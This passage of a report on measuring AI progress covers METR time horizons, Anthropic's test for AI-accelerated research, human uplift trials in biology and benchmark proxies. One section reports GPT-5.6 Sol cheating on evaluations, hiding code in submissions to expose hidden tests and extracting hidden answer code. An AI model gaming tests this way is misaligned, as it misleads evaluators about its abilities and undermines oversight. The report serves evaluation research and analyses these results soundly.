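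In March 2026 METR corrected its calculation, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is only a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at the four-month rate. The correction has more effect on estimates of pace over short periods. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost nothing, the gain between them would fall to 2.1 doublings, and the doubling time would rise from 3.7 months to 4.3.

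The lack of long tasks is a more serious problem. METR can measure the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% only if the model fails enough of the tasks. If a model completes most of the day-long tasks, its horizon is longer than those tasks, and METR can only extrapolate. METR therefore considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in spring 2026 it reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours". The previous Claude flagship, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the gain between them is at least 0.4 doublings, but its actual size is unknown.

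### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR also had to decide what counts as a success when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol revealed information about the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

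| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6 under the standard method, but far ahead of every model METR has measured if cheating counts as success.

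None of the treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives credit for work that Sol didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. The amount of cheating may also depend on the wording of the prompts and tasks.

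METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model when the main test has failed, but because METR used the trend to interpret Sol, Sol can't also be evidence about whether the trend has changed.

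The treatment of cheating also affects Sol's measured gains over earlier models. In 2025 METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Sol's gain over it is 2 doublings by the standard method and more than 6 if cheating counts as success. Even the smaller figure is approximate, because METR has since revised its set of tasks.

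### Anthropic's test for acceleration

A scale that covers many releases can also show whether progress is getting faster. Anthropic has a particular reason to check, because it worries about a feedback loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next. Its safety policy sets a capability threshold for the automation of AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, for example to twice its speed, because AI is doing the research.

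In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a test that uses its own version of Epoch's index. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, so its values aren't comparable with the public ones. Anthropic plots its own models by release date, using each model's best setting and leaving out any that didn't beat all the earlier ones. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and compares the slopes:

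slope ratio = points a year after the breakpoint ÷ points a year before it

The ratio is only the first stage of the test. Anthropic reasons that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't be speeding it up. If it has, Anthropic investigates the cause, and the threshold is met only if AI is responsible for the doubling.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models Anthropic used as the breakpoint. Most of that range is above 2, but a single unusually strong model could produce a ratio that high. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. That trend adds 2.3 points in two months, so an extra 5.8 points over two months makes progress look 3.6 times as fast as usual. The same extra 5.8 points over six months makes progress look 1.9 times as fast.

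The method is also prone to false alarms. Ho and colleagues, whose version Anthropic adapted, tested theirs on simulated data. It usually detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported a doubling in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. They recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation, which is how Anthropic uses it.

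Anthropic gave four reasons for not attributing the faster pace to AI. The most direct is that the people who made the advances said in interviews that AI hadn't helped them significantly. Anthropic concedes that it can't publicly support this claim because the details are sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

It also pointed out that Mythos Preview couldn't have sped up its own development, so any acceleration would be due to earlier models. For the same reason, the test can detect a model's effect only once its successors exist.

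The third reason is that productivity can rise much more than the pace of progress. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that the reported uplift would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of progress. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold uplift makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. METR later said it suspected that the staff's estimates were too high, which would make the effect smaller still. Anthropic had also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than people had first thought, or different from what they had thought.

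### Later cards

If Mythos Preview had marked the start of a faster trend, later models should have kept pulling away from the old line. They haven't so far. Anthropic gives these values in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1:

| Model | Release (2026) | Anthropic's index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 159.5 | 156.3 to 165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 160.7 | 157.4 to 167.1 |
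| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the index rose 2.5 points in just under three months, or about 11 points a year. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview was a "one-time event" that moved the whole line up without making it steeper. The values fit that reading, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a faster pace.

Anthropic calculates the intervals by repeating the estimate 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The three models' errors probably rise and fall together, so the differences between the models are likely to be more certain than the intervals imply. But if the benchmarks are a sample from a larger pool, the intervals are too narrow, because removing a fifth of the benchmarks changes the result less than drawing a new set would. The usual correction would make the intervals about twice as wide.

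Anthropic applied the same threshold to its next releases and found in July that Opus 5 didn't cross it. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates the model's research abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, but far short of what would be needed to replace the company's researchers. It reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of speed attributable to AI, and that outside testing supported this.

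Anthropic announced two more models on 9 November (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic again decided that it hadn't crossed the threshold, but this time the decision was harder to defend. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing a METR report from a few days earlier. METR estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times as fast.

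METR's estimate is for a different model, which Anthropic uses internally, although Mowshowitz describes the two as reasonably close in ability. Even so, an estimate of 1.9 with a possible high of 3 can't show that the true value is below 2.

### Why a steady pace doesn't rule out AI acceleration

METR's estimate seems to conflict with an index that shows no further change of slope. It need not, because the two measure different things. METR compares the current pace with what it would be without AI, while the slope ratio compares the current pace with the past. The ratio has two parts:

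slope ratio = (change in the pace without AI) × (change in AI's multiplier)

Suppose progress without AI would now be half as fast as before, perhaps because the easier improvements are gone, but AI doubles the speed of research. The slope ratio is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the line on the graph stays straight. Conversely, if a lab doubles its pace by training much larger models, the ratio is 2 even though AI has contributed nothing.

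Some evidence suggests that AI is already making up for a slowdown. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that internal use of recent models has been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". If that is right, progress would be slower without AI, and Anthropic can't rule out acceleration by AI from a steady index as confidently as it did in April. Anthropic also uses other internal measures, but it redacts many of them from its public reports and says they would be slow to show a very recent change.

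To attribute a faster pace to AI, someone has to estimate what the researchers would have achieved without it. A lab could withhold its models from some teams at random and compare results, but that would be expensive, and teams share ideas and code, so those without the models could still benefit from them. Interviews and surveys are easier, but they depend on people's judgement of how their work would have gone without AI.

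### Comparing the scales

The two scales agree fairly well where they overlap. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models to fit a formula that predicts METR's horizons from their ability scores, then checked it on the rest. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In this formula, doubling the horizon corresponds to roughly 4.5 points on the public index.

That conversion is risky for the newest models. METR's January table gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. Astra's 17-point gain over GPT-5 converts to nearly four doublings, which would put Astra's horizon near 50 hours. That is three times the longest horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure, so nobody can check the estimate with the current tasks.

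On both scales, progress also appears to have sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.95 that spring, and METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to four, a factor of 1.75. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI development shapes which benchmarks people build, so both scales could contain the same distortion. For example, if labs began training models more heavily on the kinds of tasks testers often use, both lines would steepen even if models had improved no faster at everything else.

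Epoch's index can compare models that have no test in common, and it covers several subjects at once. But it reduces each model to one number, and models with the same number can have quite different strengths. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images, where Google's Gemini models did better. The index also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its weight, although the questions would be the same. Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, but these don't help with other subjects, such as biology.

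METR's unit is easier to explain to an outsider, because most people have some idea of what a four-hour task is. But the scale mainly covers software tasks that testers can score automatically. A model's time horizon could double while its ability to plan a laboratory experiment stays the same.

When a model improves unevenly, its overall score can hide the ability that a safety team is looking for. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses an unreleased Anthropic model that was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. But it scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic trained it for research and left out many general skills.

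According to Anthropic's card, METR found a similar imbalance within research when it tested Mythos 5.1. The model did markedly better than Opus 5 at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear score and constant feedback. METR considered this result consistent with above-trend progress in such skills. The model was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual arguments, where judgement matters more.

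## What a model's gain says about what people can do

Benchmarks test models on their own, so a gain between versions is only indirect evidence of how much more people can do with the new one. To measure that directly, researchers have to give the model to some people and not to others. Very few have done this with more than one version.

### How a trial measures human uplift

A human uplift trial needs a task, an outcome that researchers can score, and random assignment of people to a group with the model and a control group without it. The control group should have whatever people would otherwise use, which usually means the internet without AI tools. One of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of programmers, who had autocomplete long before AI assistants. A trial of an assistant will probably find less uplift if the control group has autocomplete than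 if it has a plain text editor.

Control groups are hard to keep away from AI. Another practitioner pointed out that anyone can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug elsewhere. Participants also know which group they are in, and their expectations may affect how well they do. Researchers can at least avoid telling scorers which group each piece of work came from.

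*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Without it, researchers can't tell whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's output.

### The change in uplift between versions

Suppose that researchers randomly divide people from one population into three groups, with no model, the old model and the new one. All three groups do the same task. The change in human uplift from the old model to the new one is

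[Ȳ(new) − Ȳ(none)] − [Ȳ(old) − Ȳ(none)] = Ȳ(new) − Ȳ(old)

where Ȳ is a group's mean outcome. The control group cancels out, so the change is just the mean outcome with the new model minus the mean outcome with the old one. If the researchers express uplift as a ratio, the control group cancels in the same way, and dividing the new model's uplift by the old one's gives Ȳ(new) / Ȳ(old).

Only a trial that includes both versions directly measures how much better people do with the new model than with the old one. In separate trials, the control groups' scores may also differ. Suppose that in a first trial, people with the old model score 30 and the control group scores 10. In a second trial, people with the new model score 40, but the control group scores 20 because ordinary search has improved. Uplift is 20 points in both trials, even though people with the new model scored 10 points higher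 than people with the old one.

The model's benchmark score doesn't appear in the formula. How much of a gain reaches people depends on what else the task requires. Imagine a project with a planning step and a laboratory step, both of which must succeed. People follow the model's plan, which is right 41% of the time with the old model and 59% with the new one. The laboratory step succeeds 10% of the time whichever model they use. If the two steps are independent, the overall success rates are

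old model: 0.41 × 0.10 = 4.1%
new model: 0.59 × 0.10 = 5.9%

The model gained 18 points but people gained only 1.8. Both gains are 44% in relative terms, so a report that gave only ratios would hide the difference. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.8-point gain.

### Why people may gain more than the score suggests

The example assumes the new model doesn't help in the laboratory. If it could also work out from a photo why an experiment had failed, and this raised laboratory success from 10% to 15%, the overall rate would be 8.9%, more than twice the old rate.

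Small improvements in reliability can also add up over a long task. If a project takes ten separate pieces of advice and all of them must be right, a person using a model that is right 90% of the time will succeed about 35% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, the person will succeed about 60% of the time, so a 5-point gain in the model's accuracy raises the person's chance of success by 25 points. This matters most to novices, who may not notice when the advice is wrong.

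A model can also become easier to use without scoring any higher. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In early tests, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 with its deep research mode seemed to solve this, but volunteers complained that the long answers slowed them down. Neither problem would have affected the score on a multiple-choice virology test.

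The final version of the pilot tested o1, the model with the 18-point virology gain, on people. Ten employee volunteers with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four in the o1 group and three in the internet group had succeeded. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck. Because nobody used GPT-4o, the pilot can't show whether people benefited from o1's gain over it.

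People also get better at using models. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might get little from a model now but succeed with it after six months of learning about AI. Human uplift can therefore rise between two trials even if the model hasn't changed.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* provides the best evidence on novices in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no hands-on laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

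Participants had five tasks that used harmless materials and together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and didn't say which materials to use. The group with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

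Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance as completion of the three core tasks of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI either considerably reducing people's chances of completing the tasks or more than doubling them.

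The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a separate survey, experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs of figures were far too high, but the ratio between the forecasters' two rates, 2.25, still lies inside the interval. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

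On single tasks, the group with AI usually did a little better. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, which was significant. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because being assigned to the AI group might have affected how many sessions people attended. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

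Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They estimated that AI makes completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely. They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and each step except the final one in molecular cloning was reached by a larger share of the group with AI than of the group without it.

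These results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help, mostly in getting started and making progress. They count against a very large effect, such as a fivefold rise in success on a typical task, but they don't show that the models gave no help.

An earlier trial had the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people, which found no sign of uplift. All the participants did surprisingly well, even those with only the internet, so a model had little room to improve their results. A trial can measure uplift well only if the task is hard enough that many people fail without the model, but not so hard that almost everyone fails with it.

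### The same models on biology benchmarks

Hong and colleagues chose models that had done well on biology benchmarks. One of them was Claude Opus 4, which participants could use throughout the trial. Anthropic reports its scores in the Claude 4 system card of May 2025, and they look much more impressive than the trial results:

| Skill | Opus 4 on a benchmark | Novices with AI in the trial |
|---|---|---|
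| Laboratory protocols | At or above the human baseline on ProtocolQA | Somewhat more successful at cell culture |
| Molecular cloning | At or above the human baseline on CloningScenarios | No more successful than with the internet alone |
| Virology | Above the experts' average of 22.1% on SecureBio's virology test | No clear difference in virus production |

The comparison is loose because participants could choose among many models and the benchmark questions don't match the trial's tasks. Still, the contrast in cloning is striking. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner than those without it, but weren't more likely to order the right ones.

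Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or recognize a bad answer. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the group with AI never uploaded a picture. But people who used AI more were no more successful at cell culture, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Some of what they needed may be easier to learn by watching, since both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

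The trial shows that a model can match experts on a written test of a skill without enabling novices to perform it. Because the trial compared AI with no AI, it doesn't show how much people gain when one model replaces another.

### Trials with more than one version

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with running a human uplift trial. Most of the public evidence on different model versions also comes from Anthropic.

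In the Claude 4 card's trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Each group had 8–10 people. (*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists the sample size as not provided, but the card gives this range.) The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

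| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The difference between the two models is 21 points. Anthropic doesn't define its ± figures, but if they are 95% margins, the margin on the difference is about ±17, so people probably wrote better plans with Opus 4. However, the two models are a smaller and a larger one from the same generation, so the trial doesn't compare a model with its predecessor. The Sonnet group also used an early version of Sonnet, which Anthropic thinks was less capable than the released one.

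For comparison, the card gives an uplift of 1.53 for the predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from an earlier round of the trial. The rise to 1.70 for Sonnet 4 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in groups of this size. The size of the change also depends on how the trial was marked. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists an uplift of 2.1 from the original Sonnet 3.7 card, apparently for the same trial before Deloitte updated its rubric. Comparing 2.1 with 1.70 would suggest that Sonnet 4 helped people less than Sonnet 3.7 did.

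All the participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors that would have stopped their plans from working. Anthropic calls written trials like this "substantially weaker proxies" for the real world, where people also need materials, persistence and practical skill. Hong and colleagues estimated a much smaller effect in the laboratory, which supports that caution.

Later trials cover more versions. For a written task about reconstructing a virus, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists uplift ratios of 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, taken from the Opus 4.5 system card of November 2025. If all three ratios use the same control group, people scored about 8% higher with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4. The list omits group sizes and margins of error, and an 8% difference could easily be due to chance in a small trial.

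Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included a trial on virology protocols. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. An unofficial wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives 11.6 for the control group (and 6.5 for Opus 4.6). Compared with the control group, Opus 4.6 prevented about 5.0 errors and Mythos Preview about 7.3. The difference is 2.3, the same as comparing the two model groups directly, because the control group's average cancels out.

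This is one of the few cases with both a benchmark gain and a human result for the same two models. On SecureBio's virology test, Mythos Preview scored 57.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. That is about 18% fewer wrong answers, while the critical errors in people's protocols fell by about 35%. The improvement in people's work seems at least as large as the improvement in the score, although wrong answers on an exam and errors in a protocol are hard to compare. Participants only wrote protocols, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a laboratory.

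Anthropic still used people to test Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026. But according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic now focuses on whether its models can replace or speed up expert researchers, because it already assumes they can significantly help novices. That makes new comparisons of novices across versions less likely. No laboratory trial of novices with a 2026 model appears to be public.

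### Models that change before the trial ends

Trials take so long that the models they test are often out of date by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after their last session, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in the meantime. Participants also got two newly released models during the trial, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models, and nobody can isolate the effect of any one version.

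The comparison with the control group remained fair because everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the same model version for the whole trial, and treats a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

Researchers can't always keep a model at the same version throughout a study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more requests while his team was preparing a cybersecurity study. The developer had updated the model without changing its name, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If a change like that went unnoticed over three months, he said, researchers would be "comparing apples and oranges".

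Researchers also can't simply repeat a trial when a new model appears, because they have to recruit new people, and by then the public may have become better at using AI. One practitioner said that if reviewers asked for results on another model, the team couldn't just rerun the study as it could a benchmark. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company, so the interviews may miss solutions developers have found internally.

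The practitioners want developers to guarantee access to a fixed, labelled version for as long as a study lasts. One also suggested phased releases. Companies often give a new product to some customers before others. If they chose the first customers at random, they could compare their results with those of customers who still had the old version. That would measure Ȳ(new) − Ȳ(old) directly, at little extra cost. It would work for office tasks or programming, where customers already use the models, but not for weapons.

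### When a new model changes what people do

In every trial described so far, the researchers set the tasks. At work, people choose many of their own tasks, and a better model changes their choices. In May 2026 METR set out three measures of productivity uplift that differ for this reason:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster AI makes the work that people did before they had it.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work that people do now would take without AI.
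- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable people's total output has become.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends half her day on each type of work, so she now produces four documents and eight code changes.

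With AI, her old workload of four documents and four code changes would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new workload takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, as METR supposes for illustration, that uplift is about 41%.

The gap between the three measures widens as AI gets faster. If a code change takes an engineer five hours without AI and one hour with it, the same engineer using the same model has an uplift of 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

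*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that the measures always come in this order if people divide their time to produce the most value and if doubling every output doubles the total value. METR acknowledges that the order could reverse if people misjudge how much AI helps them or use it for practice.

The same arithmetic applies when a new version replaces an old one. If a company tests both on the tasks that people did with the old model, it will tend to underestimate the benefit, because it ignores the work that people switch to. If it uses the tasks that people do with the new model, it will tend to overestimate the benefit. The overestimate can be enormous for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill say that one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one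 at the first attempt. Each app might have taken him months without AI, but he had hardly built any before, so they can't have been worth much to him.

This is a reason to be careful with surveys such as the one in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. If they were thinking of their current work, including tasks they would not have attempted without the model, their estimate is closer to uplift on new tasks and probably exceeds the uplift in value.

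The method people choose matters for dangerous tasks too. A new model might not help with the method researchers chose for their trial, yet might make a different one practical. One practitioner warned that finding no uplift with one method doesn't rule it out with others.

### Benchmarks as early proxies

Despite these problems, there is a good case for using benchmarks first. A lab can run one on every new version, with the same questions and no participants. If it waited for a full trial each time, the model would usually be on sale, or obsolete, before the results arrived. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using the results of past trials to estimate uplift from benchmark scores:

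U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

U is human uplift, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight fitted to the trial results. A lab would put a new model's scores into the formula and run a trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift exceeded a preset limit.

Very little data exists to fit such a formula. The framework's review contains nine uplift ratios from five evaluations, which used different tasks and scoring. Newer models also tend to do better on almost every benchmark, so a handful of trials couldn't show which benchmark scores predict uplift and which merely rose at the same time.

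The Claude 4 card shows how much the choice of benchmark could matter. It has results for three models on the weapons-planning trial and on several automated tests, two of which appear here:

| Model | Uplift in the planning trial | Long-form virology task | Knowledge questions answered better than experts (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | Lowest of the three | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 0.55 | 17 |
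| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 0.83 | 17 |

On the long-form task, in which the model designs a workflow and writes laboratory protocols, the models rank in the same order as in the trial. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored the same, and both scored below Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considers those questions unreliable because people marked the answers by hand. Sonnet 4 also did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on SecureBio's virology test, although its uplift in the trial was slightly higher.

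A test of long, connected work plausibly predicts planning better than a quiz does. But three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The long-form task and the trial are also both written exercises, so they don't show that the task predicts success in a laboratory.

A proxy also stops working once models reach the top of its scale. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk have saturated quickly, with models scoring well above human experts. Two models could get almost the same score on such a test even if they had very different effects on what people can do.

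To validate a benchmark as a proxy for changes in uplift, researchers would have to use it to predict a result they hadn't yet seen. Before a trial with an old and a new model, they would publish the change in people's outcomes that the benchmark gain implies, with a margin of error. They would repeat this for several pairs of versions, including pairs with little or no benchmark gain, which could show whether people sometimes benefit from improvements the benchmark misses. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows why the prediction has to come first. Forecasts for it failed, even though it is easy to explain afterwards why novices found cloning difficult.

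How accurate the predictions should be is debatable. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that uplift on harmless substitute tasks should have a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the dangerous tasks they stand in for. A correlation of 0.25 would explain only about 6% of the variation, which seems far too little to base a release decision on. Elsewhere the framework has a stricter threshold, under which a substitute task should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. Meeting that threshold could still leave most of the variation unexplained.

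Researchers also disagree about how strong the evidence from a trial should be. The guidelines paper recommends claiming a new effect only if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 0.5% of the time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* uses the conventional 5% threshold and recommends trials large enough to detect a dangerous effect 95% of the time, because missing one is worse than a false alarm. The second standard is better for safety decisions, but a lab advertising a benefit to customers should meet the first.

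Romero-Severson and colleagues reject significance testing for these studies. They argue that people vary too much and that researchers learn more by recording where each person gets stuck. Such records from a small study can't measure a change between model versions, but they would help researchers choose what a benchmark should test. If novices fail because they can't tell whether their cells are healthy, a model that scores higher on planning questions is unlikely to help them more.

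## Using version comparisons in decisions about risk

A lab usually has to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, before anyone has measured how much the model helps people. Comparisons with earlier models are often the quickest evidence available. They bear on three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Is the new model more capable than the last one?
- Has it crossed a capability threshold, the level at which the lab's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards?
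- Does releasing it add risk to what people can already do with existing models and tools?

A gain between versions can show that the new model is more capable, at least at whatever the test covers. But it is little help in judging whether the model is near a threshold unless the lab also knows how far below the threshold the old model was. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes results on Novel Compiler, a programming test on which Anthropic treats a 90% pass rate as equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 70.4% and the later Claude Mythos 5 scored 85.3%. Mythos 5 was still below 90% after a gain of about 15 points, but a successor would pass 90% by gaining only 5 more.

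A lab can also leave its safeguards unchanged when a new model scores lower than an earlier one. Sonnet 5 scored 45% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 50% for Opus 4.7 and an average of 22% for human experts. Anthropic kept its protections against biological misuse because it still couldn't rule out that Sonnet 5 gives significant help to people with only basic technical training.

Anthropic defines its thresholds in words, as abilities to help certain people do certain things, not as these test cutoffs. A lab has to infer from the scores whether a model has such an ability, and trials with people show that this inference can be unreliable. It is even harder to infer from scores whether a release adds risk, because risk also depends on what other models people can use and how well the safeguards work.

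### Comparison as a trigger for testing

Thorough safety testing takes weeks and needs outside experts, so a lab can't repeat all of it for every small update. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a rule for deciding when to do it. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two criteria was enough:

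- The model did better on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, by the equivalent of at least four times the "effective compute".
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra training that would have produced it. A fourfold increase means the new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have if Anthropic had trained it with four times the computing power. Better algorithms also raise effective compute, so a lab can reach a fourfold increase without using more hardware. Anthropic described the concept as fairly new and said it might switch to a different measure.

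The second criterion is based on calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to measure the gains from better prompting and fine-tuning. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. If a model met neither criterion and the officer didn't order an assessment, no further testing was necessary.

The best part of this rule is its baseline, the last fully tested model. Suppose Anthropic fully tests model A and then releases B, with twice A's effective compute, and C, with twice B's. C has four times A's effective compute, so it needs a full assessment, even though it has only twice as much as its immediate predecessor.

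A fixed multiple doesn't account for how close the old model was to danger. Anthropic partly allowed for this in a footnote. If an assessment put a model just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

The numbers were partly a practical compromise. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the first policy required tests every three months. Anthropic once finished three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months so its staff wouldn't have to rush elicitation. It also admitted that, with its techniques, it couldn't confidently predict how much safety buffer a set of tests provided as training scaled up.

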